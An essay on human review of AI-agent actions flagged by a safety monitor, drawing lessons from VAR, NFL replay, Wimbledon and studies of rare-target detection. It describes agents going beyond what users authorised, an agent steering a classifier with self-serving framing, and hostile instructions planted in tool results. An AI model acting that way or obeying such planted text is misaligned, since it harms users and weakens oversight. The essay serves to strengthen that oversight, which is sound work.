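The way officials see the footage can change their judgement even when nobody has offered an opinion. Spitz and colleagues asked 88 elite referees from five European countries to judge 60 tackles from UEFA matches. Each referee saw half at normal speed and half at quarter speed. Slow motion multiplied the odds of a more severe sanction by about 2.5. For a typical tackle that experts considered worth a yellow card, their model implies that slow motion raised the chance of a red card from about 6% to 13%.

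Accuracy was 63% in slow motion and 61% at normal speed, a difference that was not statistically significant. Referees' greater severity in slow motion corrected some lenient decisions but made others too harsh. For a typical tackle that deserved a red card, the model's estimated chance of a red was about 41% at normal speed and 63% in slow motion. Where the experts would have shown no card, the chance of the referee agreeing fell from about 49% to 28%.

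Spitz and colleagues think slow motion makes a player seem to have had more time to act, so the foul looks more deliberate. They cite an earlier experiment in which people watched footage of a shooting during an attempted robbery. The odds of a unanimous verdict of first-degree murder were four times higher among juries that saw it only in slow motion.

*Is the perception of intent by association football officials influenced by video playback speed?* (Mather and Breivik, 2020) found no such general effect among 80 professional English officials. They thought the contact was deliberate 53.8% of the time in slow motion and 56.3% at normal speed, not a significant difference. Slow motion made incidents that had led to a yellow card look milder and those that had led to a red look worse, so the two were easier to tell apart. The officials agreed with a panel of senior referees about 55% of the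 time at both speeds.

The studies differed in ways that could explain the conflict. Spitz and colleagues showed the same action at both speeds, so their slow clips lasted four times as long. Mather and Breivik made every clip six seconds long, so their slow versions showed less of the build-up. They also showed each incident twice and grouped incidents by the match referee's decision, whereas Spitz and colleagues used the expert verdicts.

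Neither study found that slow motion made officials noticeably better at choosing the sanction. But it can help with facts. Spitz and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which it helped referees decide whether there had been a foul, especially at corners, where several players may be pushing at once. This fits IFAB's guidance in the 2019/20 laws, which generally reserved slow motion for facts such as the point of contact and normal speed for the intensity of a challenge. Mather and Breivik think IFAB could relax that restriction. IFAB's caution seems reasonable, since the effect on severity is still disputed and a replay at normal speed takes only seconds.

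UEFA now recommends a standard order for what the referee sees at the screen:

1. The clearest angle on the alleged offence, with a frozen image if necessary, to establish what happened.
2. Two or three close-up replays at half speed, to examine the details.
3. Two or three wider replays at normal speed, including the build-up and several seconds afterwards, to judge intensity and context.
4. The most conclusive image in support of the referee's decision.

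Whether officials see slow motion or normal speed first probably matters little. When Mather and Breivik showed slow motion first, officials rated the contact as heavier than when they saw normal speed first, but their judgements of intent and the sanction did not change significantly. A bigger weakness is that UEFA's sequence opens with the alleged offence, closes with an image chosen to support the decision, and does not require the referee to look for the best evidence against the VAR's recommendation.

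### How far back a review should look

The two disputed decisions at the 2026 World Cup depended on where the review began. Egypt were leading Argentina 1–0 in the round of 16 when Mostafa Ziko scored a second goal. The VAR recommended a review because Egypt's Marwan Attia had stepped on an opponent's foot earlier in the move, more than 80 metres from where Ziko scored. The referee disallowed the goal, and Argentina won 3–2. Angela Schneider and Guanpeng Zhou of Western University, who describe both cases, put the time between the foul and the goal at 17 seconds in one passage and nearly a minute in another.

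FIFA doesn't limit how long an attacking move can last or how far it can travel. Former referee Chris Foy thought the foul and the goal were part of the same move because the ball kept travelling forward. Another former referee, Mark Clattenburg, thought they were too far apart in time and distance to be connected. The two disagreed about how much of the footage was relevant, although they agreed on what it showed.

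In Norway's quarter-final against England, Erling Haaland pushed England's Elliot Anderson to the ground as a corner was being taken, and Norway scored from the rebound. Under the new rule on offences before a restart, the referee cancelled the goal and had the corner retaken. Norway lost 2–1 after extra time. The review apparently did not cover the earlier jostling between the two players. Seeing it might have made Haaland's push look like a reaction.

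Schneider and Zhou propose a test for whether a review should include an earlier event. The review should go back far enough to cover anything that could change what the offence was, who was responsible or what should follow. It should stop where possession, the players' positions and the chances to challenge for the ball had all reset. The test would not settle every case, since Foy and Clattenburg could still disagree about when play had reset, but they would be answering the same question.

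For an agent, the most important earlier event is usually something the user said. A command to delete a folder looks alarming on its own but harmless if the agent created that folder ten minutes earlier as a temporary copy. The command may also look authorised because the user approved a similar deletion, when that approval covered only one named file. The history shown to the reviewer therefore needs to go back to the instruction that supposedly permits the action, even if hundreds of steps lie in between.

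When one agent delegates work to another, part of this history can be lost. Anthropic explains that the first agent's instruction appears in the second agent's session in place of a user's message, so anything it requests looks fully authorised. Auto mode therefore checks the task when the first agent hands it over, while it can still compare the task with the user's own words. It also checks the second agent's full list of actions when the results come back. A human reviewer should likewise see the user's request, not only the first agent's instruction.

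A reviewer with three minutes can read perhaps 700 words, far less than a long session contains, so someone or something must choose an extract. That extract can mislead, just as a slow-motion clip can. A simple rule would be to show all the user's messages about the task, the flagged command, and every earlier action on the same file, account or system. The reviewer should also be able to search the rest. If the monitor chose the passages instead, it might leave out evidence that its flag was wrong.

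### What the agent's own explanation adds

Anthropic gives auto mode's classifier the user's messages and the agent's commands, but removes the agent's prose and tool results. Otherwise, the agent could persuade the classifier with a claim such as "the user implicitly approved this earlier". Tool results can also contain hostile instructions, planted in a web page or file to take control of the agent.

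When Anthropic also gave the classifier the agent's messages and the tool results, the classifier did worse on the set of real cases in which an agent had gone too far. Anthropic thinks a shorter record is easier to read and leaves the agent less room to influence the decision with its own framing. But the test added the messages and tool results together, so it does not show how much harm the messages did alone. A version given only the commands missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

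This is a measured result on agents, but it comes from a small set of cases and concerns an automated classifier, not people. A person might be better at recognising a self-serving explanation, or might find a fluent one just as persuasive.

Removing tool results also removes useful evidence. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent searched a shared computing cluster and tried to delete the job with the closest name. Without the search results, the classifier can't distinguish a job identifier the agent found there from one it made up. A human reviewer would want to see those results because they may show who owned the job. The interface could hide them until the reviewer asks for them and label them as material from outside the conversation.

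### Whether to show the monitor's score

A reviewer who knows that only 2% of flags are true is less likely to assume that every flagged action is harmful, and a well-calibrated score for the particular action would be even more useful. The monitor's written reasons may also help the reviewer notice a danger they would otherwise miss, such as a harmless-looking script that assembles a destructive command.

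However, a reviewer may count the same evidence twice. Suppose a session contains a detail that is ten times as common among true flags as among false ones, which raises the chance that the action is harmful from 2% to about 18%. If the monitor's explanation mentions the same detail and the reviewer treats that as separate, equally strong evidence, the estimate rises to 68%. If a harmful action would lose $50 and a wrong block costs $20, the reviewer should block only above 29%, so double counting leads them to block an action they should allow.

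The solution may be to show the monitor's opinion later. This table sets out a possible order.

| What the reviewer could see | Why it helps | Main risk | When to show it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's messages and the flagged command | They show what the user asked for and what the agent tried to do | A short extract may leave out a limit the user set | At the start |
| Earlier actions on the same file, account or system | They show whether the agent created or owned what it is changing | Too much to read in three minutes | At the start |
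| Results from the agent's tools | They show where a name or identifier came from | They may contain planted instructions | When the reviewer asks |
| The agent's explanation | It may reveal a misunderstanding | It may persuade without being true | After a first judgement |
| The monitor's score and reasons | They may reveal a danger the reviewer missed | Anchoring and double counting | After a first judgement |

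### A first judgement before the monitor's reasons

Reviewers should record a provisional decision, and roughly how sure they are, before they see the monitor's reasons or the agent's explanation. They can then read both and check them against the record, using the test from football of comparing a stated reason with what actually happened. They can change their minds at this point, noting which fact made the difference.

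This recommendation is an inference. The judo experiment partly supports it, because judges conformed less when they did not know the referee's score. Anthropic's result also supports it, but only for a classifier. Neither tested human reviewers of agents, and the method could backfire if people become attached to their own first answer. The method can hide the monitor's reasons, but reviewers will still know that the monitor flagged the action because it is in their queue.

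If the extra step added 30 seconds to each of the 817 daily flags in the example deployment, reviewers would spend almost seven more hours a day, at a cost of about $680. Each percentage point added to the share of harmful actions they catch would prevent about $170 of expected losses a day, so the step would pay for itself if it raised that share by about four points, from 80% to 84%. A company that doubts the step would help that much could use it only for actions that could cause large losses.

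A company could measure the benefit more easily than football can. It could randomly assign half of its flags to reviewers who see the monitor's reasons from the start, and half to reviewers who see them only after making a first judgement. Slower investigations that don't use either group's verdicts would then establish which actions were harmful. By the usual statistical standards, detecting a rise in the catch rate from 80% to 90% would take about 200 harmful actions in each group. At 17 a day, the example company would have enough in a little over three weeks, but detecting a rise of only four points would take several months.

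## Keeping the human stage working under volume, routine and silence

A reviewer can have good evidence and a sensible standard and still let a harmful action through. Cases may arrive faster than anyone can read them. After seeing hundreds of harmless actions, the reviewer may start approving out of habit. The monitor may also stop working without anyone noticing, because a broken monitor and one that has found nothing wrong both produce no flags.

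### When too many cases arrive at once

In February 2026 Troy Vincent, the NFL's executive vice president of football operations, said the league regretted five of its 171 replay decisions from the 2025 season. Four of them came in games that started at 1 p.m. Eastern time, when more games overlap than at other times. Kahler (2026) reports in *Payton, Vrabel express concern over replay errors in early games* that Vincent blamed "volume". According to the Associated Press (2026), games were stopped for replay 322 times that season, and the New York replay centre made the decision in 171 of those cases.

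Five errors in 171 decisions is a rate of about 3%, but five is too few to show that the early slot is more error-prone. Vincent didn't say how many of the 171 decisions came from early games. Let *s* be their share, and suppose that every decision is equally likely to be wrong. The chance that at least four of five errors fall in the early slot is then

5*s*⁴(1 − *s*) + *s*⁵

which is about 5% if a third of the decisions came from early games, 19% if half did and 34% if 60% did. Unless early games produced well under half of the decisions, the pattern could easily be chance. The count could also understate the problem. If the staff were too busy to look at a play, there would be no decision to regret.

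People in the league disagree about the cause. Two head coaches on its competition committee, Sean Payton and Mike Vrabel, brought up staffing. John Lynch, San Francisco's general manager, pointed to the smaller number of broadcast cameras at early games, although he also thought the New York staff could not give each game their full attention. Hiring more people would not supply a missing camera angle. The league could separate the two explanations by comparing errors in early games with many cameras and early games with few, but it would need several seasons of data. For 2026 it told teams who its three decision makers would be, according to NBC Sports' *Al Riveron returns to replay-review role with NFL*. This makes clear who is responsible but doesn't reduce the number of overlapping games.

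A company can avoid the NFL's uncertainty by recording how many flags its reviewers handled in each hour, as well as how many they got wrong. It also needs to plan for its busiest hours. At three minutes a flag, six reviewers can handle 120 flags an hour, which is enough for the example deployment if its 817 flags arrive evenly over an eight-hour day. If half of them arrive in two hours, about 168 flags will be waiting at the end of that time, and a new one will wait 84 minutes. To keep up, the reviewers would have to cut their time to 1 minute 46 seconds a flag, and they might do so without being told to hurry. The company could bring in extra reviewers for the peak, or decide beforehand which flags can wait and which actions to block without review.

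Individual users face a similar problem when their agents ask permission for every step. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had set the agent to run without asking, often because the alternative was hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the user approved a prompt that did not make the command's effect clear. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but the script can contain anything.

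### Anthropic's test of people who approve commands

The best measurement of how people perform under routine comes from a study Anthropic published in August 2026. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work in a coding environment set up for the study. Partway through each session, one ordinary permission prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the prompt's text changed, so approving it did no damage. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour mattered.

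They blocked the dangerous command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often only one of the two blocked the command, and the rest of this table follows from those figures.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

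The testers would have added little as a second check after the classifier. They blocked six of the 116 commands it allowed. If the testers and the classifier had made their mistakes independently, the testers would have been expected to block about 16, so the commands that got past the classifier seem to have been harder for people too.

The share of dangerous commands that testers blocked also fell during the session, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Either fatigue or habit could explain the fall. Anthropic does not report how it chose when the dangerous prompt appeared, so some of the fall may also reflect differences between testers. Those who got through 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest.

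Several features of the study limit how far its results apply to reviewers of flags. The testers may have been careless because they had no code of their own to lose, although knowing they were being evaluated should have made them more careful. More importantly, they were approving routine prompts while doing another job. A specialist reviewer sees only actions that a monitor has flagged, knows that some are harmful and has no coding task to finish. Such a reviewer should do better than 13.6%, but Anthropic did not test any. The company also makes auto mode and used the results to justify turning it on by default.

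In the example deployment, reviewers who catch 80% of the harmful actions they see would stop 13 or 14 of the 17 harmful actions flagged each day. At a catch rate of 13.6% they would stop about two, and at the 5% that testers managed late in a session, fewer than one. A company that has never measured its reviewers' catch rate doesn't know whether they stop most of these actions or very few.

### What approval rates say about attention

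Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic thinks many users click through without reading, but the approval rate alone can't show that. If only one command in 10,000 were harmful, a user who read every prompt carefully would still approve nearly all of them. The tester study is much stronger evidence because the right answer was known.

The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. This suggests that people engage more with one large decision than with many small ones. They may also reject plans more often because a plan contains more to dislike, such as an approach they would not have chosen, so a rejection does not necessarily mean that they caught something dangerous.

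Anthropic also compared sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded each one for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm meant damage on the scale of deleting rows from a production database. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The sessions came from real projects, which addresses one objection to the tester study, but users chose their own mode, and those who chose manual approval may have been doing different work.

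Being careful in general does not seem to protect people from routine approval. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents, or of worrying practices, did this more often than those who did not. Heavy users may hear of more incidents, so this doesn't show that awareness makes people careless, but it gives little support to the idea that warnings and training would solve the problem. The answers are self-reported, and the sample was not meant to represent all developers.

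A company should be wary of treating a long run of approvals as a sign that users trust the agent. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, suggests that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver.

### Why people miss what they rarely see

Psychologists have studied a similar problem in people who search X-rays and scans. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. This rise in misses when targets are rare is called the low-prevalence effect.

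*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets became rare, people needed much more evidence before reporting one, but their ability to tell targets from other items did not reliably change. Professionals such as radiologists and airport screeners did not differ significantly from novices. The effect may be somewhat smaller than the average suggests, because small studies reported larger shifts, a common sign that journals published striking results more readily.

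Signal detection theory, which Caruso and colleagues used, separates these two things. Ability is written *d′*. The amount of evidence a person requires is written *c*, which is zero for someone who leans neither way. If the strength of the evidence varies from case to case along a bell curve, then

share of harmful cases caught = Φ(*d′*/2 − *c*)

share of harmless cases wrongly blocked = Φ(−*d′*/2 − *c*)

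where Φ(*x*) is the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*.

A flag reviewer with a *d′* of 2.95 and a *c* of zero would catch 93% of harmful actions and wrongly block 7% of harmless ones. If *c* drifted up to 0.95, they would miss 30% of harmful actions, as in Wolfe's experiment, even though they could still distinguish the cases just as well. The table applies this to a day's 817 flags, using the earlier costs of $1,000 for a missed harmful action and $20 for a wrong block.

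| | *c* = 0 | *c* = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions caught | 93% | 70% |
| Harmless actions wrongly blocked | 7% | 0.8% |
| Daily cost of missed harm | about $1,200 | about $5,100 |
| Daily cost of wrong blocks | about $1,100 | about $100 |
| Total | about $2,300 | about $5,200 |

Needing more evidence when targets are rare is not irrational in itself. It reduces the number of mistakes, and it would also reduce their cost if both kinds of mistake were equally expensive. The value of *c* that gives the lowest cost is

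*c* = ln[(1 − *p*)*B* / (*pL*)] / *d′*

where *p*, *B* and *L* are, as before, the chance of harm, the cost of a wrong block and the loss from a miss. In the example, harmless flags outnumber harmful ones by about 47 to 1, but a miss costs 50 times as much as a wrong block. The two almost cancel out, so the best *c* is very close to zero. Reviewers should require about as much evidence as they would if half the flags were true and both mistakes cost the same. Their experience of the queue will push them away from that.

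In most of the experiments, targets appeared in 2–5% of cases, which is close to the 2% of flags that are true in the example deployment. But searching a picture for a shape is different from reading a session and judging what a user allowed. Caruso and colleagues note that when people sort items into categories without feedback, they may widen a category as examples of it become rarer. Reviewers of flags might therefore drift towards blocking too much. Without testing its reviewers, a company can't tell which way they have drifted.

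### Fewer decisions, planted cases and shorter shifts

The simplest remedy is to ask people less often and about more important things. An agent could request approval for a whole migration plan while automated checks cover the individual commands. The plan must list anything irreversible, or the user may approve an outline that looks sensible but contains a disastrous step. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that permission prompts should show whether an action can be undone. A prompt could say "deletes 214 files, no backup" next to the command. This would also have improved some of the uninformative prompts in the reports of damaged files.

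Many countries require airports to use a system that projects a fictitious gun or bomb into the X-ray image of a real bag and tells screeners immediately when they have spotted a fake. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such planted cases also make people better at finding real targets. Students looked for a T or an O among similar shapes, and the researchers added extra cases containing a target throughout the session. In two of the experiments, detection of real targets rose from 68.0% to 75.6% and from 68.7% to 74.4%, with no significant increase in false alarms.

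When every planted case contained the same letter, people became no better at finding the other. Eye tracking showed that people looked first at shapes resembling the target they had seen most often, which may explain this. A company that planted only dangerous deletions might therefore train its reviewers to find deletions but not data leaks. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planting cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people read each scan.

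Caruso and colleagues found that the low-prevalence effect was larger when people learned the correct answer after every case, probably because nearly every answer confirmed that there was nothing to find. Becker and colleagues gave feedback only on planted cases, all of which contained a target. The planted cases helped even without feedback, but feedback seemed to help people find the letter that appeared less often. A company could tell reviewers immediately when they miss a planted case and leave the results on ordinary flags for a weekly summary.

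Planted cases take up reviewers' time. Those two experiments used one planted case for every three real ones. At that rate, the example company would plant about 272 a day, at a cost of about $1,360, and would need its catch rate to rise by eight percentage points to break even, which is slightly more than either experiment achieved. Planting fifty a day would cost $250 and break even with a rise of 1.5 points, but nobody has measured the effect of planting so few.

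Fifty planted cases a day would still be useful, because the company could use them to measure the catch rate. In a five-day week, reviewers would see 250 harmful cases with known answers, enough to estimate a catch rate of 80% to within about five points. Over a few months, the company could also compare catch rates in busy and quiet hours. Anthropic's tester study worked similarly, with one planted command per person. Like Anthropic, a company should change only what the reviewer sees, so that a wrong approval does not run anything. Reviewers should know that planted cases exist but have no way to recognise them.

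The evidence for short shifts is mixed. *Retrospective Review of the Drop in Observer Detection Performance Over Time* explains that researchers first saw detection decline over 30-minute sessions among radar operators in the Second World War. The decline is steeper when events come quickly, the signals are faint and the task relies heavily on memory. But *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* found that experts who read mammograms mostly improved during a session. They could look at each image for as long as they needed, while radar operators had to catch blips that soon disappeared.

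Flag reviewers are more like the mammogram readers as long as they can set their own pace. They lose that control when the queue grows, so adding staff at busy times may help them stay attentive more than shortening shifts would. If the decline in Anthropic's study came from learning that prompts are nearly always safe, a 15-minute break would not reverse it. Planted cases at the start and end of shifts would show whether a company's reviewers get worse as a shift goes on.

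### How Wimbledon lost its line calls without noticing

At Wimbledon, the electronic system plays a recorded voice when a ball is out and makes no sound when a ball is in. In July 2025, during Anastasia Pavlyuchenkova's match against Sonay Kartal, someone switched off the ball tracking by mistake. Nobody noticed for three points, according to *Wimbledon blames human error for glaring mistake by electronic system* (Fendrich, 2025). Then, when Pavlyuchenkova was one point from winning the game, Kartal hit a ball clearly long and no call came. The umpire had the point replayed, and Kartal went on to win the game, though she lost the match.

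Two officials should have told the umpire that the system was down. BBC Sport's *Wimbledon announces change after line call controversy* (2025) describes a control room with 50 operators and 144 screens, so the failure wasn't due to a shortage of people watching. As long as the balls landed in, the system would have been silent whether or not it was working.

The All England Club, which runs Wimbledon, removed the operators' ability to switch off the tracking manually. That prevents the same mistake, but a power cut or software fault could still produce the same silence. For 2026 the club also introduced scoreboard signs for "out" and "fault" calls (All England Club, *Celebrating 100 Days to Go Until The Championships 2026*, 2026). These make calls easier to follow, but the absence of a sign could still mean either that the ball was in or that the system was off. A small light that stays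 on only while the tracking works would show which was the case.

A monitor of agents needs an equivalent. A long gap between flags gives some warning of a failure. If flags arrive at random around the clock, the example company receives one every 1.8 minutes on average, and only about one gap in 1,000 would last 12 minutes or more by chance. A complete failure should therefore soon be obvious. A partial failure is harder to notice. If the monitor stopped reading the actions of one tool that normally produces 16 flags a day, it would take about ten hours without a flag from that tool to be equally suspicious.

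The company can find out much sooner by sending a harmless test action through each tool every few minutes and checking that the monitor flags it. It can also have the monitor log "checked, not flagged" for every action it clears, then compare that log with the actions that ran. An irreversible action with no such entry should wait, because nothing has checked it.

### When a working system cannot see

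In Aston Villa's match against Sheffield United in June 2020, the Villa goalkeeper caught a free kick, collided with a teammate and carried the ball over his own goal line. Goal-line technology should have sent a signal to the referee's watch and earpiece, but none came, and the match ended 0–0. In a statement reproduced in NBC Sports' *Statement on Aston Villa v Sheffield United VAR, Goal Decision System error*, Hawk-Eye said that the goalkeeper, a defender and the goalpost had largely hidden the ball from all seven cameras, which it had never seen in more than 9,000 matches. The system had passed its test before kick-off and, according to Hawk-Eye, kept working throughout, so a light showing that it was working would not have helped.

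Replays showed that the ball had crossed the line, and 69 seconds passed before the next break in play. The VAR could have checked the goal. Trusted Reviews quotes a statement from the referees' body, Professional Game Match Officials Limited (PGMOL), which says the VAR did not intervene because the officials on the pitch had received no signal. The officials treated the missing signal as evidence that there had been no goal, when it meant only that the system had not detected one.

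The system needed a way to report that it couldn't detect the ball. A monitor likewise needs at least three possible results, which are "flagged", "checked and not flagged" and "unable to assess". It should return "unable to assess" when part of a session is missing, when a script is too long to read or when the agent uses an unfamiliar tool. Reviewers should also be able to open unflagged sessions, especially after a complaint. They become less likely to do so the longer a monitor runs without an obvious failure, and 9,000 good matches probably made the VAR less likely to step in too.

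### Two words with two meanings

In September 2023 Luis Díaz scored for Liverpool at Tottenham, and the officials on the pitch disallowed the goal for offside. The VAR, Darren England, correctly found that Díaz was onside. But he had lost track of the original call and thought the goal had been given. He told the referee "check complete", meaning the goal was good. The referee took this to mean that the offside call was right and restarted the match, which Liverpool lost 2–1.

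The replay operator saw the problem first. CBS Sports' *'Can't do anything'* (2023) reports that England took 12 seconds to realise what had happened. By then the match had restarted. According to the Premier League's *PGMOL release VAR audio from Spurs v Liverpool* (2023), the VAR team considered stopping it but concluded that the Laws of the Game did not allow this. The referee learned of the mistake only after the match.

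Howard Webb, the head of PGMOL, described the new procedure in the Premier League's *Match Officials Mic'd Up Pt 2*. The referee states the original call, and the VAR repeats it back. The VAR then tells an assistant the verdict before announcing it. The announcement has to name the outcome, as in "Check complete. Goal confirmed," which will immediately sound wrong if the referee has just disallowed a goal.

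Review software for agents can easily reproduce the fault. Suppose a monitor has blocked a deletion and the reviewer's screen has a button marked "Approve". One reviewer may press it to allow the deletion and another to uphold the block. As with "check complete", the meaning depends on which original decision the reviewer has in mind. Buttons that read "Run the deletion" and "Keep it blocked" would avoid this. After the reviewer chooses, the screen should repeat the verdict with the name of the file or system it affects.

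Refusals can be ambiguous too. *Let the Agent Do It?* describes a practitioner who turned down several of an agent's requests, after which the agent continued in another way. The practitioner couldn't tell whether it still respected the limit they had tried to set. After a refusal, the agent could state what it thinks the refusal covers, such as "I won't change anything on the production server", and the user could correct it.

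A company can also write a better rule than football's for mistakes that someone notices late. Reviewers should be able to withdraw a verdict at any time, and an irreversible action could wait 20 seconds after approval. Applying that wait to all of the roughly 163 irreversible flagged actions a day in the example deployment would add about 54 minutes of agent time a day, at a cost of about $27.

### When nobody answers

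In football, silence from the VAR counts as confirmation of the original call, which works tolerably because an official is watching every incident. In a review queue, silence may mean only that nobody has looked at the flag yet. If the software releases any held action after 30 minutes without an answer, a backlog will let actions run that nobody has approved. In the busy two hours described earlier, six reviewers would fall so far behind that about 108 flagged actions would run without review, two of them probably harmful.

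The company should record those actions as "not reviewed", never as "approved", or it will count them as evidence that its reviewers found nothing wrong. When time runs out, irreversible actions should stay blocked, as they would if a reviewer were undecided, and the user should be told why. If a reversible action runs, its flag should stay in the queue until someone has read it.

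## Getting different reviewers to decide alike

One reviewer may allow a flagged action that a colleague would block. The outcome then depends on who was on shift, and users can't learn what their agents are allowed to do. Football provides good evidence of how much reviewers differ, because all the video assistant referees (VARs) in a league work under the same written protocol.

### How Dutch VARs differed

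Garretsen and colleagues studied 531 matches in the top Dutch division between 2019 and 2021. VARs recommended an average of 0.97 reviews per match, and younger, less experienced and lower-ranked VARs recommended more. VARs with ten fewer years of experience recommended about 0.27 more reviews per match, though the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.07 to 0.47.

The model explains only about 7% of the variation between matches, even though it also includes the season, the teams and the individual officials. But no model could explain much of it, because reviews are rare and depend mostly on what happens in the match. About 40% of matches in the Dutch data had no VAR moments, close to the roughly 38% expected if they occurred purely at random at the average rate.

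Less experienced VARs also had the original call confirmed more often. Garretsen and colleagues infer that more of these VARs' recommendations were wrong, and compare them with less skilled radiologists in an earlier study, who diagnosed more patients with a disease but also missed more patients who had it. The evidence that more of the recommendations were wrong is weaker. The analysis of confirmed calls covers all 531 matches, including those without a VAR moment, so a VAR who recommends more reviews may have more calls confirmed simply because there are more reviews. The result for rank is also puzzling. Garretsen and colleagues code the highest rank as 1 and the lowest as 5, so the negative coefficient would mean that lower-ranked VARs recommended fewer reviews. The results for age and experience don't have this problem.

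Leagues choose which VAR works on which match, so newcomers may get different kinds of matches than experienced VARs do. A company can avoid this problem by assigning flags to reviewers at random. In the example deployment, each of five reviewers would handle about 163 flags a day. After 20 days, the company could reliably tell a reviewer who blocks 8% of flags from one who blocks 6%, though it still wouldn't know which was closer to the right rate.

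### Whether VAR removes favouritism

If all reviewers share a bias, comparing them with each other won't reveal it. Football referees have long tended to favour the home team. In the German Bundesliga's 2000/01 season, home teams received 81% of the penalties they should have had and away teams only 51%, according to a study summarised by Gasparetto and Loktionov (2023), in *Does the Video Assistant Referee (VAR) mitigate referee bias on professional football?*

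VARs work away from the crowd, so they might be expected to correct some of this. Studies disagree about whether they do:

- **Brazil:** Gasparetto and Loktionov compared cards and penalties in three seasons before VAR and three after it, 2,279 matches in all. The bias against away teams became smaller but did not disappear.
- **Turkey:** *Does video assistant referee technology change the magnitude and direction of home advantages…?* found no significant change in 1,838 matches. Home teams took 59.5% of the points won before VAR and 59.8% afterwards.
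- **Germany:** Dufner and colleagues, whose work the Turkish study describes, found a home advantage in points, goals and yellow cards before VAR but not after it. Böttger and Vischer (2024), in *Effects of the Video Assistant Referee on Games in the Bundesliga*, were less optimistic. They examined 1,880 reviewed incidents in the top two divisions and concluded that VAR counteracts referees' biases, which earlier research had found to include favouring stronger teams, only to a limited extent.
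- **Elsewhere:** The Turkish study also cites an analysis of 16 leagues that found a negligible effect on home advantage, and a Chinese study that found a weak link between VAR and a smaller one.

Empty stadiums may explain part of the disagreement between the studies. Home bias weakens without a crowd, and the Turkish study left out 492 matches played without spectators during the pandemic. The Brazilian sample includes practically every match from 2016 to 2021, and the German seasons that Dufner and colleagues studied probably overlap with the pandemic too. In the Brazilian and German studies, effects attributed to VAR may therefore have come from the missing crowds.

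These comparisons also test VARs only indirectly. VARs don't review ordinary yellow cards, so referees could still favour home teams when showing those cards even if every VAR were impartial. Teams may also win more points at home because they play better there. The older figures on German penalties are more useful because they compare each decision with what it should have been.

A company can do the same with planted cases, whose right answers it knows. It could prepare two versions of a dangerous action that differ only in the user's job title and give each to a different group of reviewers. If the reviewers allowed the action more often for a senior engineer than for a new employee, they would be giving weight to seniority rather than to what the user had authorised.

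### How the Key Match Incidents Panel votes

The Premier League created its Key Match Incidents Panel in the 2022/23 season to judge important decisions after matches. Its five members are three former players or coaches, one representative of the league and one of Pro Ref, the refereeing organisation still listed as PGMOL on the panel's result sheets. The league and Pro Ref train the members and jointly choose the incidents.

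Panel members receive the clips before the meeting, watch them again together, discuss them and vote. They first decide whether the referee's original call was correct. If they find it wrong, they vote on whether it was a clear and obvious error. Until 2026/27 the Premier League shared the full judgements only with clubs and officials, according to Stadium Astro's *Premier League to share independent body's review of referee and VAR decisions*. It now publishes them every week.

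The sheet that the Premier League (2026) published for the first round of the season lists 29 incidents, and the Premier League's sheet for the second lists 27. Together they contain these outcomes:

| The panel's conclusion | Incidents |
|---|---|
| The original call was right | 47 |
| The original call was wrong, and VAR corrected it | 4 |
| The original call was wrong, but not clearly enough for VAR to step in | 3 |
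| The original call was wrong, and VAR should have stepped in | 1 |
| The original call was wrong, but VAR could not review it | 1 |

The one missed intervention came late in Aston Villa's match against Arsenal, when Villa's Ian Maatsen caught an opponent's standing leg without touching the ball. All five members thought the referee should have given a penalty and the VAR should have stepped in. They also agreed that Maatsen should have received a second yellow card, which explains the last row of the table.

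The panel split on the original call in six of the 56 incidents, four of them challenges in the penalty area and two possible handballs. Members all agreed on the 14 calls about offside or whether a foul took place inside the area, but split on one in seven of the rest.

### Why the panel needs two votes

In three matches in 2026, the panel voted 4–1 that the referee should have given a penalty. In two of them, it then voted 3–2 that the error was not clear and obvious. In the third, where Arsenal's Jurrien Timber pulled the shirt of Liverpool's Alexander Isak, it voted 3–2 that the VAR should have intervened. Babalola (2026) reports in *EPL* that the two dissenters thought the effect of the pull was too subjective to justify intervention. Although the panel largely agreed about the referee's call in all three matches, one vote decided whether the VAR had made a mistake.

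The panel can also disagree with a referee's decision but agree that the VAR was right not to intervene. When Liverpool's goalkeeper Alisson gave away a penalty against Nottingham Forest, the panel voted 3–2 against the referee's decision but unanimously supported the VAR's decision not to intervene. The BBC's *Panel split over disallowed Liverpool goal at Man City* reports another 3–2 vote against a referee's decision, in November 2025, and the panel again supported the VAR for not intervening.

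A single vote on whether the final decision was right would blame VARs for following their instructions. A single vote on whether the VAR should have stepped in would overlook the referee's mistakes. A company reviewing past verdicts can ask similar questions:

1. Should the agent have taken the action?
2. Given the evidence available and the company's written standard, did the reviewer decide correctly?

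If a reviewer followed the standard correctly but allowed a harmful action, retraining them would not help, and the company should consider changing the standard. If the reviewer instead overlooked the user's explicit instruction not to touch the production server, the problem is the review.

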